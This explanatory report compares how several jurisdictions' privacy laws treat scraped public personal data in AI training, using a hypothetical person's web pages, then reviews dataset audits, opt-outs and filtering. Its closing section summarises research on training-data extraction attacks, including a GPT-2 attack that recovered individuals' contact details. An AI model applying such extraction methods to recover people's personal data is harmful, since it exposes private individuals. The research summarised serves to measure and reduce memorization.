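Legislators may settle some of these questions. In November 2025 the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. One new article would state that developers can rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI. The Commission's version also called for safeguards, including an unconditional right to object.

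The member states, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, opposed this article in April 2026, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. But a month later the wording was back in their draft, *AI systems may rely on 'legitimate interest,' EU simplification package draft says* (Tar and Newman, 2026) reported. They agreed on a negotiating position on 21 October, according to the Council's *Digital rulebook* (2026).

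According to Cornelißen's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), under the current text companies may process personal data without consent when developing and operating an AI system or model, on the basis of a legitimate interest under the GDPR's existing provision. Many already do so, but lawyers dispute whether they are entitled to. The text would confirm that they are.

Before the vote, Ströbele Romero (2026) reported in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* that opponents described this as a blanket permission. noyb's *AI*, a response to the Council's decision, uses the phrase "digital expropriation". Both descriptions seem too strong for the article's wording, which refers to a provision that already contains the necessity and balancing tests. Ruth could still argue that her interests outweigh a developer's. But a developer could cite the article as evidence that lawmakers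 regard AI training as a normal use of personal data, and regulators might then find it harder to rule against training in general.

A separate part of the Commission's proposal would create an exception for sensitive data that ends up in AI training despite efforts to avoid it. Developers would have to take measures against collecting such data and remove any they find. If removal took disproportionate effort, they would have to keep the data out of the model's answers and away from third parties. The exception would give the Cologne court's result a clearer legal basis. It would also place duties on the developer before anyone complained, so Ruth would not have to find the neighbour's post first.

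In comments that the Council of the EU (2026) circulated in March, Latvia objected that an exception for a single technology would undermine the GDPR's neutrality between technologies. The member states also rejected one of the Commission's broader ideas and want to keep the GDPR's existing definition of personal data, White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

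None of this is law yet. The European Parliament expects to adopt its position in February 2027, and its political groups still disagreed widely in October. The Parliament and the Council must then agree on a text with the Commission's help, so the wording on training and sensitive data could still change.

### The United Kingdom

The UK kept the GDPR's main rules when it left the EU, and its regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, reached a similar position on scraping. In December 2024, after a year-long consultation on generative AI, the office concluded that, given how developers then worked, legitimate interests was the only legal ground available for training on scraped personal data.

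It had become more sceptical during the consultation. In January 2024 it had accepted that most generative AI training needed large-scale scraping. By December it wanted developers to show why they could not get data in other ways, such as licensing it from publishers that collect it directly from people. It also warned that developers would struggle to pass the balancing test if they told people too little, because people usually cannot see scraping happen.

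The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lists purposes, such as preventing crime and protecting vulnerable people, for which an organisation no longer has to weigh its interest against the individual's. AI training is not on the list, so a developer that wants to use Ruth's pages must still carry out this balancing test.

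## India, Singapore, South Korea and Australia: four treatments of public data

Under the European balancing test, it helps a developer if the people in its data published that data themselves. In India, this can decide whether the privacy statute applies at all. It makes little difference in Singapore, while South Korea and Australia have rules closer to Europe's. Developers often can't tell from a crawled page who posted it, which causes them much more trouble in some of these countries than in others.

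### India: an exclusion for what people publish themselves

India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act covers companies in India and foreign companies that offer goods or services to people there. It excludes personal data "made or caused to be made publicly available" by the person it describes, and data that somebody else had to publish under an Indian law (India Code, *The Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023*, 2023). The act illustrates the first exclusion with a woman who makes her personal data public on social media while blogging her views.

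Ruth Hallam's blog post about Crohn's disease closely resembles that example. The act has no stricter rules for health data, so she would have no right to see, correct or erase a developer's copy. NALSAR Tech Law Forum, a law school publication, objects that the exclusion treats all public disclosures alike and lets companies use them for unrelated purposes.

The neighbour's forum post stays under the act because Ruth neither wrote it nor asked for it. A developer may process it only with her consent or for one of a closed list of "legitimate uses", such as medical emergencies, employment and state benefits. This list has no equivalent of Europe's legitimate interests, despite the similar name. The closest item covers data that a person voluntarily gives a company for a stated purpose, and Ruth has given the developer no data. Her consent must involve "a clear affirmative action", which rules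 out the implied consent that Canada's federal regulator accepted for OpenAI's future models. India is therefore stricter than the European Union on the forum post, though about as permissive as California on the blog post.

The other three pages depend on details:

- **The court record** is excluded only if an Indian law obliges the court to publish it. A court's habit of putting its orders online would not be enough.
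- **The newspaper story** contains quotes that Ruth gave a reporter, so she arguably caused their publication. She did not cause the publication of anything the reporter learned from her colleagues.
- **The people-search listing** probably stays under the act, apart from details that Ruth published herself or that the law required somebody to publish.

The word "caused" could widen the exclusion. NALSAR Tech Law Forum points out that the act doesn't define it, so it is unclear whether a person must act directly or intend the publication. If Ruth entered a competition and overlooked a clause that let the organiser publish entrants' addresses, then on a broad reading she caused the publication. The exclusion would then resemble California's exclusion for information that somebody else passed on.

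It is also unclear whether the exclusion applies to a fact or only to a particular copy of it. If Ruth had put her address on her own website, a developer could argue that the address was excluded wherever it appeared, including in the neighbour's post. The wording gives this argument some support, because it refers to personal data that the person has made public and does not mention pages or copies. The argument would not extend to the complaint about her parking, which she never published.

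The government has described the exclusion more narrowly than its text suggests. In August 2024 a minister told the upper house of parliament that scraping publicly available user data remained subject to the act, including its consent requirements. Law School Policy Review (2026) finds this hard to reconcile with the statute. The minister's statement is correct for posts about other people, but the act's blogging example contradicts it for posts people make about themselves.

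Journalists are concerned because the act has no exemption for journalism, so a newspaper may need a legal ground to name somebody in a story. Hindustan Times' *Vaishnaw seeks open discussions with editors on DPDP concerns* (2026) reports that the technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, denied intending to curtail press freedom and invited editors to discuss the framework.

None of these rules protects Ruth yet. On 13 November 2025 the government brought into force the act's definitions and the provisions establishing its regulator, but it delayed the exclusion, the consent requirement and people's rights by eighteen months. Anandan (2026), in *India’s GDPR-Inspired Privacy Law Leaves State Power Unchecked*, gives 13 May 2027 as the date these take effect and notes that the Supreme Court is considering a constitutional challenge to the law's exemptions for the state. The act counts storage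 as processing, so a developer that scrapes the neighbour's post before that date will apparently need a legal ground to keep it afterwards.

### How could a scraper tell who posted a page?

California's exclusion protects a company that reasonably but wrongly believes that a person published some information. India's has no such wording and seems to depend on who actually published the information. A developer that wants to rely on India's exclusion has several kinds of clue about who that was, but none is conclusive.

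The web address is the easiest clue to check. It can show that a page comes from a court or a government register, but not whether a law required publication. An author's name is more useful for blogs and social media. If the account and the text both name "Ruth Hallam", she probably wrote it, unless the account belongs to an impersonator or another Ruth Hallam. If Ruth uses a pseudonym, a developer may not recognise that she published the text. Software can also check the grammar, since "I was diagnosed" suggests self-publication and "she parks across my drive" does not. But people quote and repost one another, and a copied first-person story has the same grammar as the original.

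These clues help only if they remain after the developer processes the data. Developers strip menus, advertisements and code from crawled pages before training. If this step also removes the author's name, nobody can check it later from the training text alone. Singapore's regulator recommends provenance records, which document where training data came from and could preserve the author's name and the page's web address.

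A page can contain both exempt and non-exempt data even when its author is correctly identified. Ruth's blog post might mention that her sister has the same disease, and readers might add comments about their own relatives. Ruth made her own diagnosis public, but she could not do so on her sister's behalf. A developer would therefore have to determine who published each fact about each person. To do that reliably, it might need to link accounts to real people, which is the problem businesses raised against California's SB 435.

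Small error rates would also matter at this scale. If a corpus contained 100 million pages on which somebody describes another person, a classifier that mistook 1% of them for self-published pages would let through a million pages that Indian law protects. A social network can classify its own posts more accurately because it knows which account wrote each one. The Indian exclusion may therefore favour companies like Meta over developers that scrape other people's sites, although even Meta doesn't know whether the people described in a post agreed to it.

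### Singapore: consent depends on access, not authorship

Singapore's Personal Data Protection Act exempts publicly available data from its consent requirement. Drew Network Asia's *PDPC update* (2026), a law firm's summary of draft guidance on generative AI, defines this as data "generally available to the public" that people can obtain with few or no restrictions. The definition applies no matter who published the data, so both Ruth's blog and the neighbour's post qualify.

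Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC) issued its final guidelines on 20 July 2026. Developers may train on personal data that is openly accessible online without asking for consent, according to Stephenson Harwood's *Singapore's PDPC issues new advisory guidance on use of personal data* (2026). Data behind a paywall, login or other digital barrier may also qualify, but the developer must consider why the barrier exists, whom it keeps out, how hard it is to pass and whether the same data is freely available elsewhere.

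The draft gave three examples of data that remains publicly available behind a barrier: public registers that anyone can pay to consult, news sites that offer a few free articles before requiring a subscription, and large forums that admit anyone who registers. The PDPC reasoned that news sites limit free articles to make money, not to keep the public out. "Publicly available" is therefore broader than "publicly accessible" in the draft, whereas in most other laws it is narrower.

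Rajah & Tann Asia's *Navigating the Collection and Use of Personal Data in Generative AI Development* (2026) reports that a developer must explain in writing why it relied on the exception if someone could reasonably argue that data behind a barrier isn't public. The PDPC also said it would require companies using the exception to state their purpose and how they reduce the risks, according to IAPP's *Singapore launches AI training data guidelines, expands PETs resources*.

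The use must still be one that a reasonable person would consider appropriate. This condition could matter for a leaked database on an open forum, which arguably meets the definition of publicly available because anyone can read it. A developer must also consider a website's terms of use, since the consent exception doesn't override a contract.

The exception still applies after a page is deleted. In its general guidelines on the act, the PDPC considers that data needs to be public only at the time an organisation collects it, because repeatedly checking whether it was still online would be too burdensome. If the neighbour removed his post the day after a crawl, the developer could still train on its copy a year later without Ruth's consent. Reynolds proposes the opposite, that exemptions should lapse when the reason for publication no longer applies.

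Ruth keeps her rights to see and correct the data, though Singapore's act gives her no general right to have it deleted. The developer can refuse access if the burden would be unreasonable or out of proportion to her interests. The PDPC recognises that such requests are hard to meet, but expects developers, where reasonable, to remove personal data from the dataset before the next round of training and to filter outputs in the meantime.

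The rules are stricter for data from a company's own users. A chatbot developer could train on the neighbour's post about Ruth without telling her. But if Ruth used the chatbot, the developer would generally need her consent to train on her conversations and would have to tell her specifically that it planned to develop AI with them. A vague reference to "new product development" would not be enough.

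### South Korea: a balancing test with expected safeguards

South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC) published a guide to using public personal data for AI in July 2024. According to KLRI, a government-funded legal research institute, the guide lets developers rely on the "legitimate interests" provision of the country's privacy act. That provision allows processing without consent if the company's interest clearly outweighs the person's rights. Under the European test, a developer fails if the person's interests override its own. Going by the wording of the two laws, a close case should therefore go to Ruth in South Korea and to the developer in Europe.

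The PIPC followed with broader guidelines on generative AI in August 2025. Developers must have a legitimate purpose, show that they need the data and weigh the competing interests, according to FinTech Global's *South Korea drafts AI data protection framework* (2025). The purpose must be specific, and the law firm Shin & Kim describes a duty to set out the system's intended uses, foreseeable misuse and technical limits. Developers can do this more easily for a tool that summarises medical notes than for a general-purpose chatbot.

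As in Europe, safeguards can change the outcome of the balancing test. The 2024 guide suggests measures such as checking the sources of training data, removing identifiers, filtering outputs and assessing privacy risks, and lets developers choose a suitable combination.

The PIPC still warned that indiscriminate scraping could infringe people's rights even if the information is public, according to Asia Business Daily's *Guidelines for the Processing of Personal Information for Generative AI Development*. Who posted the data presumably matters to that assessment, since Ruth had no say in what her neighbour wrote, but the developer does not have to prove who posted the data on every page.

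The guidelines are not binding, but Baker McKenzie's *South Korea Sets AI Standard* predicts that they will influence how the PIPC investigates data breaches involving AI, and says companies that can show they complied will have a defence. Foreign developers without a Korean office may also have to appoint a local representative. One threshold for this is holding data on a million people in Korea, according to Chambers' *Investing In... 2026* (2026), and a developer with a large web corpus could plausibly pass it.

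### Australia: public access does not make collection fair

Australia's Privacy Act regulates how organisations collect personal information. It has no general exemption for data on the open web and no European-style legitimate interests test. In October 2024 the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC) explained how the Act applies to AI training in its *Guidance on privacy and developing and training generative AI models*. The OAIC told developers not to assume that they may train on information just because it is public.

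A developer may collect only what it reasonably needs, and only by lawful and fair means. It must also get information directly from the person unless that would be unreasonable or impracticable. The OAIC regards scraping as generally covert, because people rarely know about it, and covert collection is usually unfair. But the outcome depends on circumstances such as what people would expect, how sensitive the information is, what the model is for, how much harm it could cause and what the developer does to protect people.

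Another factor is whether the person described intentionally made the information public. The OAIC distinguishes between information people post about themselves and information others post about them, so this factor applies differently to Ruth's blog post and her neighbour's complaint about her. But publishing the post herself doesn't settle the matter against Ruth, because she may not have expected anyone to train a model on it.

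Sensitive information has a stricter rule. Developers generally need consent to collect health information, and they cannot infer it from a website's failure to block scrapers. If they collect health information by accident, they generally have to delete it. Ruth wrote her blog post for anyone to read, which would usually make it easier to use, but under this rule it is probably the hardest of the five pages to use lawfully. The forum post contains no health information, so the developer would only have to show that collecting it was necessary and fair.

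Masking identifying details does not exempt a developer from these rules. The OAIC considers that a developer collects personal information even if it intends to remove those details before training. Downloading an existing dataset such as Common Crawl also counts as collection. Masking can still help make the collection fair, and the OAIC suggests leaving out sources such as public social media profiles.

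Australia treats a "generally available publication" differently from other records, which affects whether an organisation legally "holds" the information in it. The OAIC warns that a website does not qualify merely because anyone can open it. Its prominence, the nature of the information and the steps needed to reach it also matter, so a national newspaper is more likely to qualify than a neighbourhood forum.

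Recent reforms have not settled how these rules apply to scraping. In 2023 the government agreed in principle that the handling of personal information should be fair and reasonable in the circumstances, but Parliament left this test out of the amendments it passed in 2024. Those amendments let people sue over serious invasions of privacy and made doxxing a crime when it is menacing or harassing. If the neighbour had published Ruth's address to intimidate her, he could face prosecution. A claim against the developer would be harder, because Ruth would have to show that it invaded her privacy intentionally or recklessly.

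### Ruth's five pages

The table assumes that the Indian provisions are in force and that the developer trains on unmasked text. The Korean and Australian entries are estimates.

| Page | India | Singapore | South Korea | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blog post about Crohn's disease | Excluded | No consent needed | Uncertain: Ruth published it, but it concerns her health | Probably needs consent |
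| Court record of the eviction | Excluded if a law required publication | No consent needed | Uncertain | Uncertain: an official record, but damaging |
| Neighbour's forum post | Needs consent | No consent needed | Leans towards Ruth | Probably unfair to collect |
| People-search listing | Mostly needs consent | No consent needed | Leans towards Ruth | Probably unfair to collect |
| Newspaper story | Probably excluded for what she told the reporter | No consent needed | Leans towards the developer | Probably fair for what she told the reporter |

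### The burden on a developer that doesn't know

India's rule is the hardest to follow for a developer that can't tell who posted a page. A wrong guess may leave it with no legal ground for using the data, and the exclusion includes no defence for honest uncertainty. The cautious approach is to assume that every doubtful page was posted by someone other than the person it describes and leave it out, which would remove much of the informal writing that OpenAI says its models need.

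In Singapore the developer doesn't have to find out. It must check how people get access to a page and record its reasoning if a barrier makes it unclear whether the page is public. Ruth herself must discover that the developer has the neighbour's post and then ask it to correct what he wrote.

A South Korean developer that doesn't know who wrote each page can assume that none were written by the people they describe, and add enough safeguards to justify using them all anyway. It must assess the corpus carefully, but it doesn't have to investigate each author. An Australian developer can make the same assumption when it judges fairness, but it must also search for health and other sensitive information, whoever posted it. Software can find such information in the text more easily than it can establish who wrote it, though it will miss indirect references to an illness.

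Better masking would therefore help a developer most in South Korea and Australia, where it counts towards the legal assessment. It would protect Ruth just as well in India, but the developer would already have collected and stored the neighbour's post without her consent. Anandan notes that the Indian government can exempt classes of organisations and, for five years, suspend any provision. Developers that want to keep scraping forums may find it easier to seek such an exemption than to work out who wrote each post.

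## Scraped datasets: what they contain and what has changed them

A rule about public data changes what a model learns only if it changes what developers collect or keep. Large AI companies rarely publish their training data, so outsiders have to study datasets that anyone can download. Recent audits of these datasets found identity documents, health details and millions of email addresses. Since 2023, website owners have blocked AI crawlers from a lot of text, and some developers have begun to filter what remains. Privacy law seems to explain only a small part of these changes.

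### The CommonPool audit

DataComp CommonPool is a collection of 12.8 billion captioned images for training image models. Its creators built it from pages that Common Crawl had saved between 2014 and 2022, and released it in April 2023. They distribute captions and links instead of the images, so each user runs a script that scrapes the images again. By 2025 people had downloaded CommonPool and its smaller versions 2.2 million times. It is unclear whether any commercial model has trained on it, but the image generators Stable Diffusion and Midjourney trained on parts of LAION-5B, an older dataset with much of the same content.

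Hong and colleagues audited a random 0.1% of CommonPool, or 12.8 million samples, which they downloaded in April 2025 with the script's default settings. They used software to read text inside the images, then ran a detector for personal details on that text and the captions. The detector often flagged random digits as account numbers, so they checked its results by eye before counting anything as a document.

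They found credit cards with names and security codes, driving licences, passports and US Social Security numbers. One picture showed an unconscious child in a hospital bed, and the caption gave the child's full name and condition. They did not estimate how many identity documents the whole dataset contains.

The researchers did estimate the number of CVs. They ran a keyword search on a thousandth of the dataset and found 3,770 candidates, of which 3,634 could still be downloaded. Discarding illegible pages, obvious fakes and other kinds of document left 805. They then looked for each person online and kept a CV only if a LinkedIn profile, news story or similar page matched it on at least three details, such as a job title or a graduation year. The 168 CVs that remained imply about 168,000 in the whole dataset, with a 95% confidence interval of 136,000 to 200,000.

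The researchers' headline figure, "at least 136,000", is the bottom of that range. It is also conservative because it excludes anyone without a public profile. If all 805 CVs were genuine, the full dataset would contain about 800,000 genuine CVs.

Of the 168 confirmed CVs, 112 gave a physical address, and some mentioned a disability, a religion or a criminal record. Some also included referees' contact details or children's dates of birth. If the CV's owner posted it, India's exclusion would cover the owner's details but not other people's.

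#### How well the face filter worked

CommonPool's creators tried to protect people by blurring faces. An automatic detector marked the faces in each image, and the download script blurs the marked areas unless the user turns blurring off. To test the detector, Hong and colleagues ran a second one, made by Amazon, on 100,000 random images. In 1,445 of these, only Amazon's detector found a face. The researchers looked at those images and saw a real human face in 854. Across the whole dataset, that means 100 to 119 million images with faces that the script leaves unblurred.

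The original detector had marked faces in about 25,000 of the same 100,000 images, some of them wrongly, so it missed only roughly 3–4% of the images with faces. Most of the missed faces were tiny and so harder to recognise, but 52 of the 854 images came with a name. Blurring also does not remove names from captions, and the creators did not mask those names or remove identity numbers.

The creators trained models on images with and without blurred faces and found that the filter had little effect on performance, so they could have used a more thorough one.

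#### Links that no longer work

All of CommonPool's links worked when its creators built it, but 21% failed two years later. Many of the pages had disappeared. In about a fifth of the failures, the website refused access, and one site that supplied 0.4% of the sample had added a login screen. The dataset still contains the captions for images whose links failed, and people who downloaded those images earlier still have them. The script that downloads the images ignores robots.txt files but obeys a separate instruction that a site can attach to each image.

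### Personal data in text corpora

Captions are a poor guide to the text that language models learn from. The best recent count of personal information in English text comes from Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026). In *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, they searched the Pile, a public corpus of 383 billion tokens from 2020, using patterns for email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses (the numbers that identify devices on the internet). They checked 250 matches of each type by hand and multiplied each type's total by the share that were real.

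| Type of data | Pattern matches | Estimated real items |
|---|---|---|
| Email addresses | 16.4 million | 12.6 million |
| IP addresses | 7.8 million | 4.4 million |
| US and Canadian phone numbers | 1.3 million | 278,000 |
| The same, with the +1 country code | 172,000 | 29,000 |

These estimates leave out anything the patterns missed. More importantly, no simple pattern can find a name, a street address or an illness. The neighbour's post about Ruth Hallam contains her name and home address but would not add to any row of the table.

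In *Detecting Sensitive Personal Information in Japanese Pre-Training Corpora for Large Language Models*, Minamoto, Oda and Kawahara (2026) examined 2.61 million web texts that originally came from Common Crawl. Software found a person's name in 1.06 million of them, or 41%. Two small language models then searched for facts that Japan's privacy act treats as sensitive, such as medical history, disability and criminal proceedings. When both flagged a text, a larger model made the final decision, with some manual corrections.

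This process identified 1,216 texts, about one in 2,100. At that rate, the full corpus of 184 million texts would contain roughly 86,000. The true number is probably higher, because the researchers discarded any text that only one of the small models had flagged. Medical history was the most common category, so Ruth's blog post about Crohn's disease is typical of what they were looking for. The count does not separate private individuals from public figures.

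Personal data also passes from one dataset to the next. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) reports sensitive personal data in 4% of a collection of scanned documents such as CVs, invoices and employment forms. The data included 2,342 Social Security numbers, dating from a time when US employers routinely used them to identify staff. Four other datasets drawn from the same archive also contained Social Security numbers, so removing them from one dataset would have left them in the others.

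### What the privacy regulators asked for

In August 2023 a group of privacy regulators issued a joint statement on scraping. Sixteen regulators issued a follow-up in October 2024, after talks with companies including Meta, Microsoft and X. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Concluding joint statement on data scraping and the protection of privacy* (2024) repeats the first statement's main points, which are that publicly accessible personal information is subject to privacy law in most jurisdictions and that social media companies and other websites must protect it from unlawful scraping. The second statement added that companies training AI on data from their own platforms must comply with privacy law, according to DataGuidance (2024), a legal information service.

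The statements explain how regulators read their existing laws and do not create new ones. To act on them, a regulator still has to find a breach of its own country's statute. The phrase "in most jurisdictions" also does not mention exclusions such as California's.

It is hard to find evidence that the statements changed what developers collect. Privacy Laws & Business' *16 global DPAs tell social media companies to be mindful* reported that the regulators decided formal enforcement was unnecessary because the companies had cooperated. That shows the talks went well, but there seems to be no published measurement of scraping before and after them. CommonPool and the Pile can't show whether the statements had an effect, since both are older than the first statement.

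Any effect would also be difficult to isolate. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) notes that Common Crawl already leaves out pages that require a login, and therefore much of social media. Platforms have commercial reasons to keep rivals away from their users' posts, whatever regulators ask. A platform that blocks scrapers can still train on those posts itself, as Meta did in Europe.

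### Website owners opt out

The growth of robots.txt restrictions is much better documented. The Data Provenance Initiative, a research group that audits training data, tracked them in three large web corpora, and *terms.txt* (2026) summarises the results. In April 2023 almost no sites restricted AI crawlers. A year later the restrictions covered more than 5% of all tokens in the corpora, and more than a quarter of tokens from the most actively maintained sites. Terms of service restricted 45% of the text in one corpus, but they often contradicted the same site's robots.txt file.

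*How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) covers the 50 web domains that supplied the most images to an English-language portion of CommonPool. Sites that supplied 27% of these images now disallow Common Crawl's crawler by name from all their pages, and sites that supplied 47% do the same for OpenAI's. These sites are very large, so the percentages don't describe the web as a whole. The images remain in CommonPool because its creators used pages that Common Crawl had saved earlier.

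Most of these owners were probably protecting their business rather than the people on their pages. In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) took a corpus of educational web pages and removed every site that blocked AI crawlers in January 2025. The sites that lost the most pages were mainly publishers of news, science and health information. Some of the biggest had begun to block OpenAI's crawler in mid-2023, months before the New York Times sued the company for using its articles without permission. The blocking and the lawsuit are part of the same dispute over copyright.

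The corpus lost 8% of its tokens, but personal blogs made up a larger share of what remained. The share of documents containing a long passage from the New York Times fell by only a quarter, and many of the remaining matches were copies of blocked articles republished on other sites.

If Ruth's local newspaper blocks crawlers, its story about her ward may disappear from future corpora, unless another site has reprinted it. Whoever controls her blog's robots.txt file, possibly the hosting company, decides whether the file allows crawlers to collect her own post.

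#### Lawsuits and criminal law

Legal action has changed some datasets more directly. During litigation in Illinois, Clearview agreed to stop collecting residents' faces. LAION, the German non-profit behind LAION-5B, withdrew that dataset in December 2023 after a researcher found child sexual abuse images through its links. Eight months later, it released a version without the detected links. A patient whose leaked medical records were in the same dataset had less success. According to Hong and colleagues, one of the dataset's authors replied that the website hosting the images was responsible.

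Copyright has also encouraged developers to build corpora from public-domain and openly licensed text, such as the Common Pile, the successor to the Pile. But a copyright filter does not remove personal data, and a court record like Ruth's might pass the filter more easily than the newspaper story would.

### Apertus: applying opt-outs to old crawls

Apertus is a family of language models from two Swiss universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. The developers published the weights, code and data recipes in September 2025, so outsiders can see what they removed. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) write in *Apertus* that they chose the filters to comply with the EU's AI Act and similar laws. They trained the larger model, which has 70 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens.

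A crawler normally checks robots.txt only when it visits a page, so the pages of a site that opts out later stay in older crawls. The Apertus team ranked websites by how much text they supplied and tried to fetch the current robots.txt files of the top million English domains and the top million non-English ones. If a file barred AI crawlers from a page in January 2025, the team deleted the page from every crawl back to 2013. It kept the text of sites whose files it could not retrieve. The filtering removed about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of the multilingual ones.

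The team's masking was much narrower. Software searched for email addresses, IP addresses and international bank account numbers and replaced them with placeholders. It did not look for names, street addresses, phone numbers or health conditions, and it skipped mathematical text and code, where false alarms are common. All five of Ruth's pages could have entered the corpus with her name on them, and the people-search listing would have kept her phone number.

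Apertus has another safeguard, a training method called Goldfish loss, which leaves about 2% of tokens out of the calculation that adjusts the model's weights so that the model cannot easily learn a passage word for word. To test the method, the team added passages from old books to the corpus up to 128 times each. Given the start of a passage, the model reproduced the rest no better than for passages it had never seen.

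The method failed for some famous texts, such as Shakespeare's plays and the US Constitution, which appear on many websites with small differences in layout. The 50 tokens before each token determine whether the method skips it, so a changed line break can cause it to skip different tokens in each copy. The model can then learn the whole text from the copies together. It might learn an address in the same way if several people-search sites list it in slightly different formats, although the team tested only long passages, not short facts about people.

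#### What the opt-outs cost

The larger Apertus model averaged 67.5% on a set of general language tests, about the same as the 67.3% of Meta's Llama 3.1 model of the same size. It did worse on factual knowledge, scoring 58.9% against Llama's 66.7%. The two models differ in many other ways, and the team did not train a second Apertus without the filters, so these scores do not show how the filters affected performance.

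Fan and colleagues, some of whom also worked on Apertus, made a fairer comparison. They trained two small models of 1.5 billion parameters that differed only in whether the corpus included sites that had opted out. Across ten tests of general knowledge and language, the model trained without those sites averaged 42.8% and the other 42.5%. Removing another 1,158 news publishers hardly changed the result. The researchers think that smaller sites and republished articles supplied the same facts.

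Medicine was an exception. With the blocked medical pages added back near the end of a longer training run, the score on a set of biomedical questions rose from 61.4% to 63.0%, and the score on a test of health and science claims rose from 44.5% to 46.9%. Larger models may lose more or less, and the experiment did not measure losses from masking. Still, the results give developers little reason to claim that respecting opt-outs would ruin a general-purpose model.

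### Does one global corpus make national laws irrelevant?

If every developer starts from the same crawl, national rules on collection might hardly matter. A company could gather its data where the law is loosest, train a single model, and filter its answers to satisfy the strictest country it sells in. California's exclusion would then influence what models learn everywhere, and stricter laws elsewhere would affect only their answers.

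Most large language models rely on Common Crawl. Even Apertus, a Swiss model designed with European law in mind, took its English web text from there. The filters that developers add don't closely follow national law. Subramani and colleagues note that Dolma, a corpus from a US research institute, was masked using an older set of patterns that covered email addresses, IP addresses and US phone numbers. Dolma therefore has some protection for phone numbers that Apertus's corpus lacks, even though most US state privacy laws exclude publicly available data.

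A law may also not cover the people who compile a dataset, for reasons unrelated to public data. Hong and colleagues think California's act probably does not bind CommonPool's creators if they are academics or a non-profit, because it covers only for-profit businesses. The act may bind a company that trains on CommonPool, but nobody keeps a list of such companies. Someone who found her CV in the dataset would have to identify each company and send it a separate request.

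Other countries' laws still apply when a developer moves its collection to a permissive country. A British Columbia court applied the province's privacy act to Clearview, an American company that had left the province, and Australia's regulator treats downloading a dataset such as Common Crawl as collection in its own right. The loosest law prevails mainly because regulators seldom enforce the stricter ones against foreign developers.

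Developers who start from the same crawl can also end up with different corpora, because each chooses what to remove. National law can have some influence on that choice. Japan's data protection act covers personal information even after it has appeared online, and generally requires consent to acquire sensitive facts. In June 2023 the Japanese regulator warned OpenAI to keep such facts out of its training data. Minamoto and colleagues built their classifier to help developers comply with these rules, and were the first to study the problem systematically in Japanese. OpenAI's masking tool, which the company described to Canada's regulators during their investigation, may be another example of national law's influence. Training a separate model for each country would be very expensive, so a filter that one country demands could protect people in all of them.

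Data from a company's own users is easier to divide by country than scraped data. Meta knows roughly where its users live, and it delayed its training in Europe and gave people there a way to object. A developer that relies on Common Crawl doesn't know where the people described in the crawled pages live.

The claim that the strictest law governs output is the weaker half of the argument, because a company can filter answers in one country only, or withdraw its service there, as OpenAI did in Italy for a few weeks in 2023. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it no longer controls the model's answers. Hernández-Cano and colleagues give this as a reason for filtering Apertus's data before training, since anyone who downloads the model can train its safeguards away. If a published model has learned Ruth's address, the developer cannot block the answer on somebody else's computer.

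## Extraction attacks: what models memorize about people

Even when a model's weights are published, they are only numbers, so researchers have to prompt the model and compare its output with the training data to find out whether it has learned someone's address. These extraction attacks have recovered real people's phone numbers, email addresses and postal addresses. Researchers have also found that a model is much more likely to memorize a detail that appears many times in its training data.

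### What counts as memorized

*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) calls a passage "extractably memorized" if someone without the training data can find a prompt that makes the model reproduce it word for word. Researchers who have the training data can use an easier test, in which they give the model the text just before a passage. If the model continues correctly, the passage is "discoverably memorized". The usual version of this test requires 50 correct tokens, or about 25 words, so it is designed for long passages rather than short details such as house numbers.

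Both definitions give a yes-or-no answer, but chatbots choose their words partly at random, and the same prompt can produce different outputs. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, therefore measure a probability. If one attempt yields the target with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p, and n independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

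1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose a certain prompt produces Ruth's address with probability 0.001. Someone who tried it once would almost certainly not see the address. In a thousand attempts, the chance of seeing it at least once would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%, and in about 3,000 attempts it would be 95%. The attacker would still have to recognise the right address among the wrong ones. If the attacker is looking for a phone number instead, they can sometimes check a result by dialling it.

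Hayes and colleagues applied this measure to Pythia, a research model, using 10,000 passages from the emails of Enron, a collapsed US energy company. The emails are public and are part of the Pile, the dataset Pythia was trained on. The usual one-attempt test recovered 1.3% of the passages, and the figure rose to 9% with unlimited attempts. The usual test can overstate the risk of extraction within a few attempts, because it always takes the model's most likely next token, while a chatbot often picks a different one.

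A correct output can also be a lucky guess. To allow for this, *Extractable Memorization from First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) compared Wikipedia passages from a model's training data with similar passages written after its training ended. The model correctly continued 7.5% of the training passages for 10 tokens, but it also did so for about 1.8% of the passages it had never seen. Prediction alone could therefore account for about a quarter of the apparent memorization. With 50 tokens, the model correctly continued only 0.7% of the training passages and almost none of the unseen ones.

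An email address is short and often guessable from a name and an employer, so a single correct address is weak evidence of memorization. Under Cooper and colleagues' stricter definition, text counts as extractably memorized only if the model is more likely to produce it than comparable unseen text and a realistic number of attempts is enough to produce it. A model can store much more than anyone could extract in practice. In Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* met the first condition, but only 12.3% met both when the researchers allowed 100,000 attempts.

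### The attack on GPT-2

The first extraction attack on a large language model targeted GPT-2, which OpenAI had trained on 40 gigabytes of text from public web pages. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) had GPT-2 generate a large amount of text, then selected 1,800 outputs to which it gave an unusually high probability compared with a reference, such as a smaller model. OpenAI checked these against the training data and found that 604 were memorized.

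Outside national and international news, 46 of the memorized outputs named individuals. Another 32 contained contact details, half for businesses and half for private individuals. One output gave a person's full name, postal address, email address, phone number and fax number.

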